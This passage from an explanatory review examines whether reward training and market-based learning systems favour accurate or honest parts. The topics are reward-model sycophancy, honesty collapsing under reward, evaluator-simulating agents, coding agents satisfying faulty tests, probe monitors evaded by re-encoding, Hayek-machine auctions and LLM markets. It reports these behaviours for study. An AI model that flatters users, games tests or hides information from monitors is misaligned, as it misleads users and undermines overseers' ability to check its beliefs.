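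The score gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. With the usual method of fitting scores, its sign is that of the average log odds that raters prefer agreement. A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make this positive. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth pair. The average log odds are then

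(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09

so the reward slightly favors correction.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the number of candidate responses grew, choosing the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

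Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreeing with false views, which is the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires reliably detecting both that a response agrees with a view and that the view is false. They suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because raters then reward agreement with their own misconceptions.

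### Do rewarded falsehoods spread inside the network?

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that training on human feedback does not simply change what a model says while leaving its knowledge intact, because the training changes the same parameters that encode the knowledge. Experiments would have to show whether the knowledge changes too.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earned a reward of b, even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earned r, but only if the model also correctly listed everything that does follow. On an underivable puzzle, the false answer always earned b, while an honest attempt earned p × r on average, where p was the model's chance of getting the list right. One starting model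 had a p of 0.77, so honesty earned more on average only if r was at least 1.3 times b.

This comparison predicted the outcomes well. When pr started above b, the model ended every run answering more than 20% of the underivable puzzles honestly. When pr started well below b, honesty usually collapsed. When pr started at 0.95 times b, honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs, because practice raised p before the honest attempts died out. In control runs, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all nine control runs where pr started below b, because the reward no longer favored better lists.

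To find out what happened inside the network, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before this training and left it unchanged. In the ten collapsed models they tested, the probe still scored derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores of underivable puzzles had risen, so the probe's original cutoff now classed 55 to 98% of them as derivable, matching the models' false answers. It was as if two groups of puzzles that once scored −2 and +2 now scored +1 and +3, still far apart but both above a cutoff of zero.

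Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. They seem right that the models still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, but the shift shows that reward changed more than the final choice of words. The starting model answered almost every underivable puzzle honestly, so the probe could have learned a mixture of "this is derivable" and "the answer will be 'derivable.'" Training would then have changed the part that reflects the coming answer and left the part that reflects the truth. Measurements before training fit this explanation, since an update on one puzzle moved the answers to all the others by nearly the same amount, as a change in a single shared bias would. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task. Training lasted at most 200 steps, so longer training might still erode the distinction.

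Comparisons of ordinary models before and after post-training give mixed results:

- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements hardly changed. Probes fitted to the base model of Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well on its post-trained versions as probes fitted to those versions.
- Ying and colleagues found a larger change for answers altered to match a user's. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions with 70 and 8 billion parameters.
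- *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined a distinction between two groups of tasks instead of truth. A new probe separated the groups perfectly after reinforcement learning, but the direction it used had turned by about 63 degrees on average.

An old probe can therefore fail because the information has moved, and a new probe can succeed even if the model now represents that information differently. Post-training also usually includes imitation, so the first two comparisons can't isolate the effect of reward. This evidence shows that reward can move the internal signals researchers would use to check a model's beliefs, but it doesn't show reward replacing a true belief with a false one throughout a network.

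### Honest answers and answers that raters would accept

Raters can't see a model's beliefs, but they can reward true answers on questions they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that this can't guarantee honesty on the other questions. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. If a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. When an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answer is also truthful, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

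However, an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct, may earn as much reward as an honest agent. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 programs as working or faulty, and both agents match every label. The agents later examine 100 programs, 30 of which have bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent reports the bugs it finds, while the simulator labels all 30 programs as working.

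For this case, the paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, only the simulator can earn the most reward in all situations. The coding assistant with faulty tests is in this position. The paper also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either agent, just as reward on the 2025 questions couldn't separate the 2025 character from the 2026 one.

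An evaluator's random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If it reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a true answer earns a point 90% of the time and a false one only 10%, so answering truthfully still earns more reward on average.

The impossibility result assumes that feedback depends only on behavior and that training doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it might be in practice. It doesn't establish how often training would produce the simulator. Real training does favor some components over others that earn the same reward, as the grokking experiments showed, and it could favor the honest agent if honesty were simpler than predicting the evaluator. Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem, because they reward honesty only where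 someone scores the answer, and the model must also be honest where nobody can.

The result also doesn't cover feedback based on a model's internal activity, which could in principle distinguish the two agents even when they give the same answers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters partly on such feedback, using probes that read this activity, and reduced both sycophancy and cheating on tasks. But training then also favors changes that lower the probe's score, and a network can lower it by encoding the same information in another form. In most of their experiments, a newly fitted probe could still find the information. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward, but it could become much less reliable when training also adjusted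 the network directly to change the score.

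## Do learning systems built as markets select accurate parts?

In some learning systems, the parts hold money, pay for influence and go bankrupt. These systems record what each part has earned, so we can check directly whether the accurate ones survive. An ordinary neural network keeps no such record, so researchers have to infer which components reward has strengthened.

### Auctions for the right to act

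John Holland's classifier systems were probably the earliest of this kind. They consist of simple rules that read messages from a shared list and post new ones, some of which trigger actions in the world. Each rule has a strength, which serves as its money. A cycle has four steps:

1. Rules whose conditions match a current message bid an amount based on their strength.
2. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids to the rules that were active in the previous cycle.
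3. If an outside critic finds the resulting action useful, the rules active at that moment gain strength.
4. Bankrupt rules disappear, and new ones replace them with some starting money.

Holland called this payment scheme the bucket brigade because money passes backward from rule to rule. A rule that acts long before any reward arrives can still earn money, since later rules pay for the opportunity it created.

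*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) points out that Holland's scheme could create money out of nothing, which causes inflation. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, has stricter property rights. One agent at a time owns the right to act and sells it to the highest bidder. The buyer pays the previous owner, performs one action, and keeps any reward plus whatever the next owner pays. An agent's bid is separate from its wealth. Rich agents can also fund new agents, often copies or variants of themselves, and take a share of their profits.

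Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then try a door. The door opens 70% of the time, and opening it pays 100, so holding the key is worth 70 on average. One agent bids 50 for the right to fetch the key. Another overbids, offering 80 for the right to try the door.

| | Pays | Receives on average | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key agent, bidding 50 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Door agent, bidding 80 | 80 | 70 | −10 |

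The key agent gets its 80 from the door agent, whether or not the door opens. If the door agent starts with 200 and goes bankrupt when its money drops below zero, it lasts 20 to 28 attempts on average. Suppose a door agent that bids 65 replaces it. The new agent makes 5 per attempt, and the key agent's profit falls to 15. Another agent could bid 68 and still make money, so competition pushes the bid toward 70. An agent that bid 55 to fetch a hat instead of the key would win the first auction, but if no other agent could use the hat, it would lose 55 every time.

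### A maze and some blocks

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a late version of the Hayek machine and tested it in a small maze with food in the middle. A robot starting on the left had to turn east at one point, and one starting on the right had to turn west at another point that looked the same. The agents could see only the four neighboring squares and one bit of memory, which some agents could change. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to use this bit to tell the two places apart.

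The population grew to 1,000 agents or more early on, but only eight remained at the end. All eight bid 100, exactly the reward for reaching the food, while their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. In the betting markets described earlier, a trader's influence on the price was proportional to wealth. Here the highest bid wins, so the differences in wealth among the survivors didn't reflect differences in accuracy. Selection may not be the only cause of the accurate bids, because Kwee and colleagues had added a standard learning rule that adjusted bids directly.

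The same system did worse on a harder task, copying a stack of colored blocks. Baum and Igor Durdanovic had reported five rules that together could copy a stack of any height. When Kwee and colleagues added these rules by hand, their system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. When they let the agents create new agents, progress slowed considerably, probably because each new agent outbid the working ones and disrupted the sequence. Without the hand-written rules, the system typically got stuck at five blocks. Kwee and colleagues also found the original results difficult to reproduce and described keeping the system stable as an art.

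### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) applies Baum's design to language models. All the agents use the same model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. One part of each prompt determines when the agent may bid, and another part determines what it does if it wins. When a new agent first becomes eligible to bid, its bid is set slightly above the highest competing bid, so the agent wins at least one auction. Its bid never changes afterward. All agents pay a periodic rent. Bankrupt agents drop out, and the system creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich agents or correcting those of failed ones.

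Qi and colleagues prove that selection drives bids toward expected payoffs. For a situation that keeps recurring, let V* be the highest average payoff that any eligible agent could get by acting in it, counting both reward and the next winner's payment. Let β be the highest bid among agents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt. If newcomers outbid existing agents by at most ε, then in the long run

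V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*

The upper limit holds because an agent that pays more than it receives on average eventually runs out of money. The lower limit holds because a larger gap would let a capable newcomer win the auction and still profit. In the door example, V* is 70, so if ε is 5, the winning bid ends up between 65 and 70.

A profitable agent can still go bankrupt through bad luck. The door agent that bids 65 has a 30 to 41% chance of this if it starts with 200. The theorem therefore assumes that new agents nearly as good as the best possible one keep arriving.

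It also assumes that average payoffs stay constant, although they depend on what later agents bid. As long as the door agent overpays by bidding 80, another agent can profit by bidding 75 to fetch the key, even though the key is worth less than that. Baum found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles. Qi and colleagues compared fixed bids with several alternatives, including letting the language model choose the bids, and fixed bids worked best. But a fixed bid can only match an agent's average payoff over all the situations in which the agent wins.

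The researchers compared the market with agents that had full access to each task. They deliberately limited the market's agents, which wrote short outputs in mathematics and could each use only one of four tools in financial research.

| Task | Market, average run | Market, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% (single agent) |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% (single agent) |
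| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average (another method of evolving agents) |
| Data-transfer cost, lower is better | 673 | 657 | 930 (an evolving coding agent) |

The headline result in mathematics, a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from the best run. The average run did worse than the single agent. On average, the market did better than the single agent in the other three rows and in a test of chip design.

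Auctions explain only part of the gain. In financial research, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0% when Qi and colleagues removed the auctions. It fell to 33.5% when they instead stopped making variants of successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped creating corrected versions of failed ones. The supply of new prompts therefore mattered more than the method of choosing which agent acts.

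### What an accurate bid leaves open

A bid of 70 for the right to try the door is accurate whether the agent believes it has a 70% chance of winning 100 or is certain to receive 70. As with the courier's model of the bridge, the market tests only the agent's estimate of the average payoff, not the beliefs behind that estimate.

An accurate bid can also support the wrong rule. If the coding assistant's two rules bid against each other for each task, the rule of satisfying the tests breaks even at a bid of 1 point and the rule of following the specification breaks even at 0.95, so the first can outbid the second.

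This problem remains even with a better auction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a version of the Hayek machine in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The designers of this version proved that it has an equilibrium that leads to the policy that collects the most reward. For the coding assistant, that policy would still satisfy the faulty tests.

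### Markets that pay for predictions

In a machine learning market, the agents bet on outcomes instead of buying the right to act. Each agent is a trained classifier that assigns a probability to each category an example might belong to. The agents trade securities that each pay one unit if their category is correct, and the market prices serve as the combined prediction. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) showed that such markets can reproduce many standard ways of combining models.

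How agents divide their wealth determines which beliefs gain influence. If they bet all their wealth on each example in turn, wealth follows Bayes' rule and eventually goes to the least wrong agent. Storkey and colleagues also studied agents that split their wealth equally across all the training examples and bet on them at the same time. Repeating this process finds the best mixture of agents instead of the best single agent.

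When the two traders who believed 0.6 and 0.8 bet on one toss at a time, the price settled at 60 cents. They could instead split their money each round over a large set of tosses, 70% of which land heads. If the first trader starts with 80% of the wealth, the price starts at 64 cents. The first trader's share falls to about 79% after one round and approaches 50% over further rounds, which moves the price toward 70 cents. The traders' errors cancel at that price, although both traders keep their wrong beliefs.

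Storkey and colleagues tested the simultaneous version with 20 decision trees taken from a random forest, a standard method that averages many such trees. The market's probabilities were better than the forest's on all seven data sets, as measured by the log score. Only one test, on images of letters, separated the possible reasons. In that test, making the agents more cautious than logarithmic traders helped more than shifting wealth toward better trees, because the market then gave more weight to categories on which the trees agreed. The trees were about equally good, so selection could make little difference. Storkey and colleagues expect selection to help more when some of the agents predict poorly.

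### Prices that nobody can exploit

A market can also have accurate prices without making its accurate traders rich. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a market in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price serves as the system's probability that the statement is true. A separate process slowly produces proofs.

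The main requirement is that no trader with limited computing time can exploit the prices, which means making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares worth $10 and makes 50 cents a day from then on, so these prices can be exploited. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of this work, defines limited computing time as time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days, but notes that the exact limit isn't crucial.

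Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this requirement. Each day their algorithm combines the orders of a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which the combined trader would make no trades. A trader can improve these prices without having an opinion on whether a statement is true. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar. The algorithm has to remove such gaps, or the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

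Each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. Otherwise a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, since a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't.

The resulting prices have many of the properties of good beliefs. In the long run, about 80% of statements priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that this fraction converges. The price of "this distant digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if the digit is too hard to calculate in time. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the prices of new theorems in the series approach a dollar, often long before a proof appears.

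Calibration can still look poor for long periods. Suppose a billion statements all depend on whether the same distant digit of π is even. A reasonable price for each is 50 cents, but they will turn out to be all true or all false. The guarantees also set no useful time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say no program can calculate in advance how long the prices will take to become accurate. They offer the algorithm as a theory of good reasoning, not a practical tool.

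### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adapts this approach to choosing actions. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised reward between 0 and 1. It must meet two conditions. First, its own reward estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and the total amount by which actual rewards fall short of promised ones must keep growing across those tests.

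Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids what it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example

1/(n × i²)

for hypothesis number i in round n. For each hypothesis, these allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so one that has lost its money through bad luck eventually gets another chance. But the average amount paid out per round goes to zero, so the allowances can't support lasting overestimates.

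Suppose that in every round the agent can either take 0.6 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a distant binary digit of π, which is too hard to calculate. One hypothesis promises 0.6 for the certain option and always breaks even. Another promises 0.9 for the bet. Once the first hypothesis can afford its own bid, the second can win only by bidding at least 0.6. It receives 0.5 on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.1 per test. If it is first on the list, its allowances over a million rounds add up to about 14.4, enough for fewer than 150 tests on average. In nearly all the other rounds, the agent takes the 0.6.

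These tests measure only the rewards of the chosen actions. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between two options. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent would refuse it and 0 if the agent takes it. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 1 fails every test, so the agent learns to take the 0.5. A hypothesis that correctly represented what the refused option would have given would gain nothing extra for it.

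### Paying for accuracy or for brevity

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effects of bankruptcy and copying without trading between agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another. An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market it lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other it lost one unit for every token it wrote.

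When an agent went bankrupt, a language model wrote its replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third group, which had no money, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and new agents with variants of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| | Fined for errors | Charged per token | Random replacement |
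|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first → last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first → last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |

The market that fined errors selected accurate agents. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and by the last round the average agent was right 94% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting, because accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount. Random replacement ended at 67% accuracy, and the gap between it and the market was statistically significant.

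In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed although wrong answers carried no penalty or reward. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this by the close link between accuracy and token use, which had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The model calculates better when it writes out its steps, so accurate agents gave longer answers and lost because of the length. Selection was also unfinished when the runs ended. The average agent still used more than the 100 tokens at which it would break even, and was losing about 60 units per round.

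None of the agents knew the payment rule or received feedback, so they could not have adapted on purpose. They all ran the same model, so selection changed only their prompts, not what the model had learned in training. The prompts that survived the fines for errors included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations," while those that survived the charge for tokens included "Silence is mandatory."
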